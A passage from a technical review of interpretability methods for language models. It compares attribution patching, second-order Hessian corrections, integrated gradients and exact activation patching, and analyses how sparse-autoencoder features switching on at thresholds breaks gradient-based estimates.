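| GPT-2 Small, subject–verb agreement | 1 | 21 | 0 |
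| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 7 | 117 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 26 | 28 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 25 | 24 | 17 |

In GPT-2 Small, the two procedures found almost entirely different circuits. The third row has a similarly low Jaccard index (0.04), but its larger circuit contains most of the smaller one. In each row, the two circuits matched the full model's answers about equally often, so this test can't show which set of scores is better.

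Better weighting removes some of the variation. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks. The circuits they found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those they found with EAP-IG, and often more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so conductance didn't gain stability by choosing irrelevant edges.

Other variation comes from the model. Wu and colleagues computed a separate circuit for each prompt, and prompts with different sentence templates often used different edges. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped. Paraphrasing prompts changed the circuits much less in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, but they averaged scores over a whole dataset before choosing edges, and they didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. If templates do use different edges,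 a more accurate integral won't make their circuits agree, and a circuit averaged over several templates may not describe the model's behaviour on any one of them.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. EAP-IG's circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small meets this criterion with an index of 1.00, but it has only one edge.

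## Does adding a second-order term fix the estimate?

Averaging gradients samples the slope of the metric at several points on the way to the replacement activation. A second-order correction stays at the original activation and uses the curvature there to predict how the slope will change. It adds the next term of the Taylor expansion to the first-order score:

Δ ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Zhang and Wang propose adding a second-order term as a general fix for attribution patching. The resulting estimate is exact when the metric is quadratic along the gap, so it is correct for both v and w in the toy model from the first section.

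### Getting the curvature without the Hessian

For a single residual-stream vector in GPT-2 Small, H has 768 × 768 entries, or nearly 590,000. The correction needs only one number from it. A Hessian-vector product supplies that number without building the matrix:

1. Run the model and backpropagate to get the gradient g, keeping a record of the whole calculation.
2. Multiply g by the fixed gap δ to get a single number, g·δ.
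3. Backpropagate again, from that number to the activation. This gives Hδ, because H contains the derivatives of g.
4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, and halve it.

Suppose M = x²y, the activation is (1, 2) and the gap is (1, 1). The gradient is (2xy, x²), so the first-order estimate g·δ is 2xy + x², which equals 5 at (1, 2). Differentiating that expression gives Hδ = (2y + 2x, 2x) = (6, 2). The correction is half the dot product of Hδ with the gap, or 8/2 = 4, which raises the estimate to 9. The exact effect is 10, and the remaining 1 is the third-order term.

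Zhang and Wang found that the correction took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching. In an ICLR Blogposts benchmark that differentiated with respect to a model's weights, a Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as a gradient in the software library JAX. In PyTorch, which Zhang and Wang used, it took four to five times as long for two transformers. Backpropagating twice also uses more memory, because the second pass needs the intermediate values of the first.

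### One product for all components, or one for each?

One Hessian-vector product can give the correction for every component in the model, but it mixes their effects. In the earlier example M = qk, where q and k both go from 1 to 0, the first-order score of −1 for patching q alone is already correct. If δ contains both gaps, q's share of the correction is +½, which comes entirely from its interaction with k and changes the score to an incorrect −½. Avoiding this requires a separate product for each component, with every other gap set to zero.

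*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions with the other 1,151 heads was 77 times its own curvature. Flipping the signs of the gaps at random and averaging many products would cancel the interactions, but reducing the noise to the size of the curvature would take about 77², or 6,000, products. Computing one product per head would take only 1,152.

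Zhang and Wang say that the correction handles all components in two backward passes per prompt, and they report 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components of Pythia-410M, but elsewhere they count its computation per head. Their accuracy results probably come from computing a separate product for each head, because the errors mostly match those of integrated gradients run on one head at a time. The short running times and the accurate estimates may therefore belong to different versions of the method.

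### Splitting the gap into steps

The multi-step version divides the gap into K equal parts. At the start of each part, it computes a new gradient gₖ and a new curvature term:

Δ ≈ Σₖ [gₖ·δ/K + δᵀHₖδ/(2K²)].

The earlier bound on what a single second-order step leaves out was L₃‖δ‖³/6. Each part is K times shorter than the whole gap, so its bound is K³ times smaller. There are K parts, so the bound on the total error is

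L₃‖δ‖³ / (6K²).

For M = eˣ with a gap of 0.8, the error is 0.106 with one step, 0.029 with two and 0.008 with four. Doubling the number of steps cuts the error to roughly a quarter, which is consistent with the bound.

### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the top-5 error, which covers only the five heads with the largest exact effects.

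| Model and task | First-order score | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, indirect object | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
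| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, factual | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On the indirect-object task, five steps remove most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. On factual completion, they remove little.

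In Zhang and Wang's table, one step cuts the top-5 error for heads by between 4% and 62%, except in the one case where it increases the error. They write that the reduction is 72% to 90%, but those figures describe the median error over all heads, which fell from 4–7% to about 1%. The correction therefore works better on less important heads.

The second-order term also works well on neurons patched before their activation function, where it cut the median error in Pythia-410M from 35% to 12%, and on the residual stream, where it cut the error from 45% to 14%. For neurons patched after the function, the error barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.0%. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the metric being nearly linear in those neurons, but then the first-order score should have been nearly exact. The remaining 4% may be rounding error, since the exact effect of one neuron is the difference between two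 nearly equal numbers.

The overall ranking of heads hardly changes. In the six combinations of model and task where Zhang and Wang report Kendall's τ for both methods, one step changed it by at most 0.015.

### Head 11 of layer 4

The correction can still change the estimates for individual heads substantially. One example is the head in GPT-2 Small whose effect on the indirect-object task is badly underestimated by attribution patching.

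| | Value | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | 0.765 | 7 |
| First-order score | 0.174 | 27 |
| After one second-order step | 0.404 | 12 |

One step closes 39% of the gap between the score and the exact effect. The head now ranks 12th, so a researcher who checks the top 15 heads would find it, but one who checks only the top ten would still miss it. Zhang and Wang credit this head with improving recovery at every cutoff they tried, but a different head must have moved up to raise the number of correct heads in the top ten from eight to nine.

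Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues list it in their original circuit as a previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. That would help explain the low score, because where later heads attend depends on what previous-token heads write, so much of this head's effect passes through other heads' softmaxes.

### Why one step can fail or make things worse

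Curvature at the start of a path may be of little help in predicting the rest of it. The table shows the second-order correction for a single attention weight, which follows the sigmoid curve described earlier.

| Change in log-odds | True change in weight | First-order | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.098 | −0.920 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 | +2.000 | +0.524 |
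| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | +3.399 | +0.907 |

In the first row, the head starts out saturated. The curve has almost no slope or curvature there, so one step predicts a fall of about 0.10 when the true fall is 0.88. In the second row, the path starts at the steepest point, where the curvature is exactly zero, so one step leaves a large overestimate unchanged.

In the last row, unlike the first, the second-order term makes the estimate worse. The linear estimate is nearly right because two errors cancel: it underestimates the steep middle of the curve and misses the flat end. But the slope increases quickly at the start, and a single second-order step extends that increase across the whole gap, which makes the estimate almost four times too large.

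Something similar probably happened in Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, where a single step more than doubled the top-5 error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a gap longer than the distance over which the Taylor series converges. They report that taking three or more steps brought the error back down, but adding a third-order term to the single step did not.

The sigmoid shows why taking more steps can work even when adding more terms doesn't. Its Taylor series around a log-odds of ℓ converges only within a distance of √(ℓ² + π²). At the starting point of −2, that distance is 3.7, but the gap is 8, so extra terms eventually make the estimate worse. Dividing the gap into five steps makes each one 1.6 long, which is well within the limit everywhere on the curve.

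Zero second derivatives cause another problem in networks that use the ReLU activation function, which is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones. Its slope changes only at zero, so a Hessian taken at any other point doesn't capture that change. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces ReLU with a smooth approximation before taking second derivatives. The language models in Zhang and Wang's tests already use smooth activation functions.

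### What the factual-recall error implies

On factual prompts, the number of steps, K, hardly affects the error. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 56.97% with one step and 56.93% with five, although the bound on the remainder is 25 times smaller with five. If the errors in Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B kept falling toward a limit, with the distance to it shrinking in proportion to 1/K², they would level off at about 64% and 49%, respectively.

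These errors are very large. In the hypothetical model described earlier, with effects of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, scoring all five components as zero gives a top-5 error of 60%. The remaining error on factual prompts is therefore comparable to missing the most important heads altogether.

Curvature is unlikely to explain all of this error, because integrated gradients levels off at almost the same values. The previous section suggested that the estimated and measured interventions may not match. If that is the cause, they could differ in the direction of patching, which Zhang and Wang describe inconsistently. Adding steps will not make an estimate of a noising effect converge to a denoising effect.

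A simple test would be to take one head on one prompt, divide the gap into smaller and smaller steps until the estimate stops changing, and compare it with the measured effect. If they still differ, the two calculations are not patching the same thing. Without this test, the factual results are weak evidence that factual recall is especially hard to linearize.

### Comparison with integrated gradients

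Five second-order steps take ten backward passes per head, the same as integrated gradients with ten points. With passes matched in this way, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two methods on seven of nine tasks. The second-order method was slightly better on the other two (3.0% against 3.3% in GPT-2 Small, and 2.9% against 3.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B).

They also claim an advantage on the difficult Pythia-410M task, where five steps gave an error of 18.0% and integrated gradients with 35 points gave 18.5%. But integrated gradients reached 17.3% with only ten points, so the comparison doesn't show a 3.5-fold saving. In another comparison, they take the median of estimates with 5, 10 and 20 steps and put the compute at "about 40". Those three runs take 70 backward passes in total, and the resulting error of 17.6% is no better than that of integrated gradients with ten points.

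In theory, integrated gradients should be more accurate than second-order steps on smooth paths if it takes the gradient at the midpoint of each segment. K second-order steps leave an error of about m‴/(6K²), where m‴ is the third derivative along the path. With the same number of backward passes, integrated gradients can use 2K midpoints, which leave an error of about m‴/(96K²), a sixteenth as much. In the exponential example, the exact effect is 1.226, while one second-order step gives 1.120 and two midpoints give 1.217.

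*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* compares integrated gradients with second-order steps on individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Integrated gradients with four well-placed points was as accurate as four second-order steps, or slightly more accurate, and took about 74 seconds per layer instead of 132.

### Comparison with integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues developed integrated Hessians to measure how pairs of input features interact. The method applies integrated gradients to feature i's integrated-gradients attribution, which gives feature j's contribution to the importance of feature i. This produces a double integral that weights the second derivatives by αβ, where α and β each run from 0 to 1. Each averages ½, so their product averages ¼.

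Janizek and colleagues show that all the terms in integrated Hessians add up to the exact change in output, so the full method gives the exact effect when only one component changes. Zhang and Wang conclude that the method makes only half of the necessary correction, because it multiplies δᵀHδ by ¼ where the Taylor expansion requires ½. Their conclusion leaves out a first-order term that the formula also contains when a feature is paired with itself. This term averages gradients along the path instead of taking one at the start. For a quadratic metric, this average adds the missing ¼ δᵀHδ.

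For component v in the toy model, the score is −2 and δᵀHδ is 1. Adding a quarter of δᵀHδ to the score gives −1.75. The full method first replaces the score with a path average of −1.75, then adds the same quarter to get −1.5, which is exact.

Zhang and Wang's results look like those of a half-sized correction. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, their version of integrated Hessians had an error of 10.2%, about halfway between 18.1% with no correction and 3.0% with five second-order steps. Across nine tasks, its error was 1.5 to 13.9 percentage points higher than the five-step method's. This gap is probably due to the missing part of the first-order term rather than a flaw in integrated Hessians.

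### Correcting a score costs more than measuring the effect

Zhang and Wang present the one-step correction as the only practical second-order method for models with 8 billion parameters or more, where they consider integrated gradients too slow. Activation patching is the more relevant comparison, and for a single component's effect, the correction takes more compute than this exact measurement. Activation patching takes one forward pass per component, while a separate Hessian-vector product takes at least one additional backward pass, which is slower.

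*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact measurements. Part of that difference arose because the researchers ran the exact measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time.

They also compared the methods on the 14,336 neurons in an MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B, using 30 prompts per task. They applied the second-order corrections only to the 256 highest-scoring neurons. Error here means the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect.

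| Method | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order score | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| One step on 256 neurons | 1.32%, 19 s | 1.76%, 19 s | 1.03%, 19 s |
| Five steps on 256 neurons | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
| Exact checks of the top neurons | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| Exact checks of every neuron | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

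The corrected errors stay above zero mainly because the other 14,080 neurons keep their original scores. Measuring the top neurons exactly gave a lower error than correcting them and took a small fraction of the time. Five second-order steps on 256 neurons took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer.

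## Why are sparse-autoencoder features a special case?

Averaging gradients and adding second-order terms both assume that the metric changes continuously as a component moves from its original activation to its replacement. Sparse-autoencoder features can break this assumption because many of them switch on abruptly. Attribution patching can still be extremely accurate when researchers take the gradient at a feature's output, but it can miss the change entirely if the gradient has to pass through the step where the feature switches on.

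### Features and their encoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites one activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one position, as a sum of learned directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and fᵢ is the value of feature i on this prompt. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the SAE does not reproduce. An SAE has many more features than x has entries, but only a few are active (nonzero) at once. One public SAE for Pythia-70M has 32,768 features for a 512-entry stream, and 16 are active at each position.

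For each feature, the encoder computes a score z, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. An activation rule then turns the scores into values.

| Rule | Feature's value | Slope | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if z > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 when inactive, 1 when active | none, only a kink at 0 |
| JumpReLU | z if z > θ, otherwise 0 | 0 when inactive, 1 when active | from 0 to θ, at the threshold |
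| TopK | z if positive and among the k highest scores, otherwise 0 | 0 when inactive, 1 when active | from 0 to about the kth highest score |

Each feature usually has its own JumpReLU threshold θ. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which *PSF-Med* (2026) uses to study medical vision-language models, learn these thresholds during training.

With TopK, a feature can switch on even if its own score stays the same. Suppose k is 2 and the three highest scores are 5, 1.02 and 1.00. If the second score falls by 0.05, the second feature's value drops from 1.02 to 0, and the third feature's rises from 0 to 1.00. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.05 for the second feature and no change for the third.

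Transcoders have the same kind of encoder as sparse autoencoders, but their purpose is to imitate an MLP layer. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda define it, a transcoder predicts the layer's output from its input, so researchers can put it in the layer's place. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several later MLP layers as well as its own.

### Before or after the threshold

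Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1, and its score is 0.9 on the clean prompt and 1.1 on the counterfactual one, so its value rises from 0 to 1.1. The table shows what happens if we estimate this change from gradients with respect to the score.

| Estimate | Predicted change in the feature's value |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the clean end | 0 |
| One second-order step from the clean end | 0 |
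| Average gradient over the whole path | 0.1 |
| Gradient at the counterfactual end | 0.2 |
| Exact change | 1.1 |

The slope is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, so its average is ½ and the estimate is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. The missing 1.0 is the jump at the threshold. Adding more points only brings the estimate closer to 0.1. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* justifies integrated gradients on the grounds that the gradient is zero at the starting point. Integrated gradients solves that problem when the function is flat at the start, as with saturated attention, but not when it jumps.

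Second-order corrections fail because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. The error bounds from earlier sections also don't apply, since they assume a finite limit on how fast the Hessian changes along the path. A smaller gap makes the relative error larger. If the score rises only from 0.99 to 1.01, the value still changes by 1.01, but the average gradient gives an estimate of only 0.01.

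We can avoid the problem by taking the gradient with respect to the feature's value. Two forward passes give the exact difference in this value, 1.1. The gradient is the slope of the metric along the direction v, and this slope exists whether or not the feature is active. If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of the feature's value, the score is 2 × 1.1 = 2.2, which is correct. The same approach works for neurons patched after their activation function.

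| Case | Gradient at the feature's output | Gradient taken before the activation rule |
|---|---|---|
| Active on both prompts | includes the whole gap | also includes the whole gap, if the feature stays active in between |
| Inactive on the clean prompt, active on the counterfactual | includes the whole gap | zero |
| An earlier component changes a later feature's value | not enough, because the change must pass through the later encoder | misses every switch |

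When ablation replaces each feature's value with its value on a counterfactual prompt, the software must also keep gradients for features that are inactive on the clean prompt. If it stores only the active ones, it misses every feature that only the counterfactual prompt activates. Zero ablation doesn't have this problem, because an inactive feature is already at zero.

Training has the same problem. A small change in θ has no effect on a feature's value unless the score is at the threshold, so the ordinary gradient gives no information about how to adjust θ. A common solution is to use a surrogate gradient, calculated as if the jump were a steep slope across a narrow window around the threshold.

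Using such a surrogate for attribution would make the estimate depend on the width of the window, and a width that makes training stable need not give accurate estimates. In the example, a window 0.1 wide adds a slope of 10 inside it. Averaging the gradient over enough points along the path then gives the correct 1.1, but the gradient at the clean end is still zero, because 0.9 lies outside the window. With a window 0.4 wide, the gradient at the clean end predicts 0.5 and the path average predicts 0.6. The wider window can also predict an effect where there is none. If a feature's score rises only from 0.9 to 0.95, the surrogate predicts a rise of 0.125, although the feature stays off.

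### Scoring features and reconstruction errors

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, take their gradients at the features' outputs. They use ReLU SAEs for Pythia-70M and JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, and treat each feature and each reconstruction error as a component. For prompt pairs, they patch by noising. If G is the gradient of the metric with respect to x, the first-order scores are

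- feature i: (G·vᵢ) × (fᵢ on the counterfactual prompt − fᵢ on the clean prompt)
- reconstruction error: G·(ε on the counterfactual prompt − ε on the clean prompt).

These add up to the ordinary first-order score for the whole activation, so the SAE only divides that score into smaller parts.

The backward pass needs two changes. First, Marks and colleagues treat ε, the difference between x and its reconstruction, as a constant. Otherwise, any change to a feature would be cancelled by an opposite change in ε, leaving x the same and giving every feature a gradient of zero. Second, they copy the gradient at x straight past the SAE. Without this step, holding ε constant would send the gradients for earlier layers back through the encoder. With it, earlier components get the same gradients as in the original model, unaffected by any threshold.

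The error terms are too large to ignore. In the Pythia-70M SAEs, they account for 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the layer and the type of activation. Removing the residual-stream errors from a circuit severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP output errors did less harm.

Errors also matter when a feature switches on. In the JumpReLU example, suppose the encoder's score is the size of the activation along v and no other features are involved.

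| | Clean | Counterfactual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's value | 0 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Reconstruction error along v | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Model's activation along v | 0.9 | 1.1 | +0.2 |

If the metric rises by 2 per unit of activation, the feature scores +2.2 and the error scores −1.8, although the whole activation contributes only +0.4. Both scores match activation patching. But patching the feature alone adds 1.1 to an activation that is already 0.9, raising it to 2.0, well outside the range between its values on the two prompts. A feature near its threshold can therefore have a large effect, even when measured exactly, mainly because of how the SAE splits the activation.

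*PSF-Med* uses a similar patch. It subtracts the change in one feature between a question and its paraphrase from the paraphrase's activation, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the reconstruction error. In control experiments, replacing the activation with the SAE's full reconstruction gave 2.4 times as much variance.

### How closely feature scores match exact effects

Marks and colleagues compared approximate and exact effects on 30 prompts that test subject–verb agreement across a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Their scatter plots show good agreement for most features and error terms, but attribution patching underestimates effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients with ten points did significantly better in those places, so they use it for their circuits. Nanda also found poor agreement between attribution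 patching and exact effects in similar places in GPT-2 Small.

The paper reports no correlation coefficients. Its plots have too few layers for Gemma-2-2B, so they evidently show Pythia-70M and provide no direct evidence about JumpReLU features. For scores taken at the feature's output, the choice of activation function should matter little, with one exception. An active JumpReLU feature always has a value above its threshold, so switching one on can't change its value by only a tiny amount.

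Zhang and Wang found near-perfect correlations for features in layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 Small, using SAEs that they describe as JumpReLU. They also report the size of the errors.

| | Layer 5 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, first-order score | 0.000048 | 0.000669 |
| Mean absolute error, one second-order step | 0.000009 | 0.000097 |

The second-order step removes 81% of the error at layer 5 and 86% at layer 9, which it couldn't do if the error came from jumps, where the second derivative is zero. These patches therefore probably changed the features at their outputs, so the only error to correct came from the smooth curvature of later layers. Zhang and Wang leave the effect of the encoder's own nonlinearity to future work. The correlations are high, but a few features with large effects could dominate them, and the estimates for other features could still have large relative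 errors.

Edges between features do depend on the encoder. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect that an earlier feature u has through a later feature d as

(gradient of M with respect to d) × (gradient of d with respect to u) × (gap in u).

The middle factor passes through d's encoder, so it is zero if d is inactive on the clean prompt. A feature that is active only on the counterfactual prompt can therefore have a high score even though every edge leading into it scores zero.

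### When a later encoder switches

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often changing one active SAE feature switches features in the next layer on or off. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs at adjacent layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one feature in the earlier layer changed which later features were active in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched accounted for 73% to 84% of the change in the later layer's feature values, measured by squared size. Reducing the earlier feature by 10% changed the active set in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

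An attribution graph maps first-order effects between features. The standard version predicts how much each later feature's score will change, but assumes the same features stay active. Li instead adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and then reapplies the TopK rule. This is the same strategy as the softmax correction for queries and keys.

The table gives the median relative error of the two predictions for TopK and ReLU SAEs trained on the same model and layers. Relative error is the size of the prediction's error divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would give 1.

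| SAEs | Earlier feature | Same features kept active | Active features chosen again |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | zeroed | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| TopK | halved | 0.781 | 0.039 |
| TopK | reduced by 10% | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| ReLU | zeroed | 0.075 | 0.022 |
| ReLU | halved | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| ReLU | reduced by 10% | 0.003 | 0.002 |

ReLU features often switched too. Zeroing an earlier feature moved at least one later feature across zero in 69% of cases, but the features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the total change. This suggests that the jump causes most of the TopK error, and that zero gradients alone cause much less error. The two sets of SAEs were also trained differently, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

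For TopK, the method has to recompute the cutoff as well as the scores. On another Pythia-70M pair, across all three intervention sizes, the error was 0.516 when Li kept the old cutoff and 0.033 when Li ranked all the features again.

Averaging gradients becomes useful again once the jump is handled separately. On SAEs that Li trained, averaging at five points and then reselecting the active features reduced the error from 0.017 to about 0.00001. The same approach should work for JumpReLU if each feature's predicted score is compared with that feature's threshold, but Li tested only TopK and ReLU.

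An exact measurement can be faster than the improved estimate, as with second-order corrections. For 48 interventions at one position, Li's method took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while rerunning the block between the two layers took 2.9 milliseconds.

### Better feature values, worse predictions of the output

Li then wrote the predicted feature values back into Pythia-70M, keeping the reconstruction error from before the intervention, to predict the change in the logit difference on subject–verb agreement. The mean error was 0.146 when the same features stayed active and 0.285 when Li's method chose the active features again. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237.

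The JumpReLU example shows how more accurate feature values can produce a worse prediction. When the feature switches on, the SAE's reconstruction rises by 1.1, but the model's activation rises by only 0.2, because the reconstruction error falls by 0.9. A prediction that keeps the old error treats the whole 1.1 as a change in the activation. In Li's TopK pairs, the combined contribution of the features that switched was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activation. Much of the abruptness therefore comes from how the SAE describes the activation, not from the model. The output test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but the toy example suggests the problem could occur wherever features jump and the prediction holds the error fixed.

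A test over two successive blocks also supports the decision by Marks and colleagues to pass gradients straight past each SAE. When Li converted the predicted feature changes back into an activation halfway, the relative error at the final layer was 0.884 with the standard method and 0.999 with the active features chosen again. The error was 0.053 when Li followed the gradient through the residual stream without stopping at the middle SAE.

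### Testing attribution graphs by intervention

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same with ordinary transcoders, and holds the ReLUs, attention weights and normalization factors at their values on the prompt, which makes the replacement model linear around that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds an error term for what each transcoder fails to reproduce, and stops the gradient at every feature so that each edge measures only a direct effect.

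These edges end at the later feature's score, before its activation rule, so no gradient crosses a threshold. The graph therefore gives exact direct effects on the scores within the frozen model, but doesn't show whether an intervention would switch a feature on or off. The software package *circuit-tracer* computes effects only for features that are nonzero on the prompt, so the graph omits inactive features that an ablation would switch on. The package also lets users set features to chosen values and observe the model's output, which can reveal such omissions.

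*DifFRACT* (2026) tests a graph's predictions for the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] by ablating features in the original model. Ablating them in the replacement model would be a weak test, because the graph describes that model by construction. When the predicted influence was low or moderate, feature pairs with similar predictions could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The comparison uses correlations, so it doesn't require the predicted and actual sizes to match.

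Other tests check only whether high-scoring features matter more than low-scoring ones. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changed features of image patches in a vision model and measured the response of a target feature in the model's summary token. The average response was 7.70 for the highest-scoring features, 0.23 for random active ones and 0.01 for the lowest-scoring ones. The changes to the highest-scoring features were about four times as large as those to the random ones, but the response relative to the size of the change was still about ten times as large (1.94% against 0.20%). This is good evidence that the scores separate important features from unimportant ones, but because the random features were all active, it doesn't show whether the method misses inactive features that matter.

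A graph can match the model's output and still misrepresent how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that, in a toy model whose algorithm was known, these transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that produced the same behaviour. Common sparsity penalties, which reward using fewer active features, encouraged this. To detect the error, researchers need to intervene on the intermediate steps in the original model and check whether later steps change as the graph predicts.

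## How can wrong scores be found without repeating every intervention?

Researchers who can't measure every component exactly have to choose which ones to measure and how far to trust the scores of the rest. They can verify the highest scores, flag scores with high curvature, patch random groups of components, or measure a small sample and use it to correct the other scores.

### Verifying the highest scores

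To verify the scores, researchers start with the largest absolute score and work down the ranking, replacing each score with the component's exact effect. This removes every false positive among the components they check. They stop after a set number of passes, or once the exact effects are too small to matter. Each check takes one forward pass per prompt pair, so checking 100 components on 120 pairs takes 12,000 passes.

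The weakness of this approach is that it's hard to know when to stop. Even if the exact effects shrink from 2.0 at the top of the ranking to 0.05 at rank 50, a false negative could be thousands of places further down.

Such misses seem to be rare. Kramár and colleagues counted the passes needed to find 90% of the top components instead of all of them, and the counts showed that their corrected method, AtP*, missed only a small minority. But a researcher who has verified 50 components still doesn't know whether a top component is missing.

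Verification is also an inefficient way to get accurate effect sizes for thousands of components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that, on subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-9B, 32 checks per MLP layer were enough to reach a total error of 1%, but reaching 0.5% took 5,472. The first few checks remove the large errors, and the remaining error is made up of small errors across thousands of neurons.

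### Flagging scores with high curvature

Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score that compares the first two terms of the Taylor expansion:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

R is the size of the second-order correction divided by the size of the first-order score. If R is 0.1, the correction would change the score by 10%. A high R means the score is unreliable.

If the terms beyond the second are small, R is close to the relative error, measured as a share of the score. More precisely, the relative error differs from R by at most αR, where

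α = L₃‖δ‖³ / (3|δᵀHδ|).

For M = eˣ, increasing the gap from 0.2 to 0.8 raises R from 10% to 40% and the relative error from 11% to 53%. The bound is hard to use because finding L₃, the limit on how fast the Hessian changes, requires probing the whole path.

The single attention weight from earlier sections shows how R can succeed or fail.

| Change in log-odds | True change in weight | First-order score | Error ÷ score | R |
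|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | 43.5 | 4.0 |
| 0 to 8 | +0.500 | +2.000 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

In the first row, saturation makes both the slope and the curvature tiny, but the curvature is large relative to the slope, so R correctly flags the score. This is the kind of false negative that verification misses. In the second row, the curvature at the start is zero, so R misses a fourfold overestimate that verification would catch. In the last row, R gives a false alarm.

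The false alarm in the last row is also a reason to measure flagged components exactly instead of correcting their scores. Adding the second-order term there would change a nearly correct score of 0.84 to 3.40.

Zhang and Wang tested R on 3,600 scores for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an error as large if it exceeded 50%. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the scores and caught 89% of the large errors, with a precision of 36%. Out of 100 scores, it would flag about 40, of which about 14 have large errors, and miss about two large errors.

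Over all thresholds, the AUC was 0.70, so in 70% of pairs the score with the large error had the higher R. But when they split the components into quarters by effect size, the AUC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest. The likely reason is that relative errors mean little when effects are close to zero. Estimating an effect of 0.0001 as 0.0002 counts as a large error, and rounding or higher-order terms can cause it without any unusual curvature. If 57% of the large errors were in the lowest quarter and R did no better than chance on them, the overall AUC would be about

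0.57 × 0.50 + 0.43 × 0.97 = 0.70.

On this explanation, R works well for the components that matter, and the low overall figure comes mostly from components that don't.

The results at the threshold of 0.3 are harder to reconcile with an AUC of 0.70. They imply that R flagged 89% of the large errors and about 31% of the other scores. If the order within the flagged and unflagged groups were random, the AUC would be 0.79. An AUC of 0.70 requires the order within those groups to be worse than random, unless the two results come from different samples. Either way, it seems safer to use R as a filter than to assume that its highest values mark the worst errors.

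### What selective correction saves

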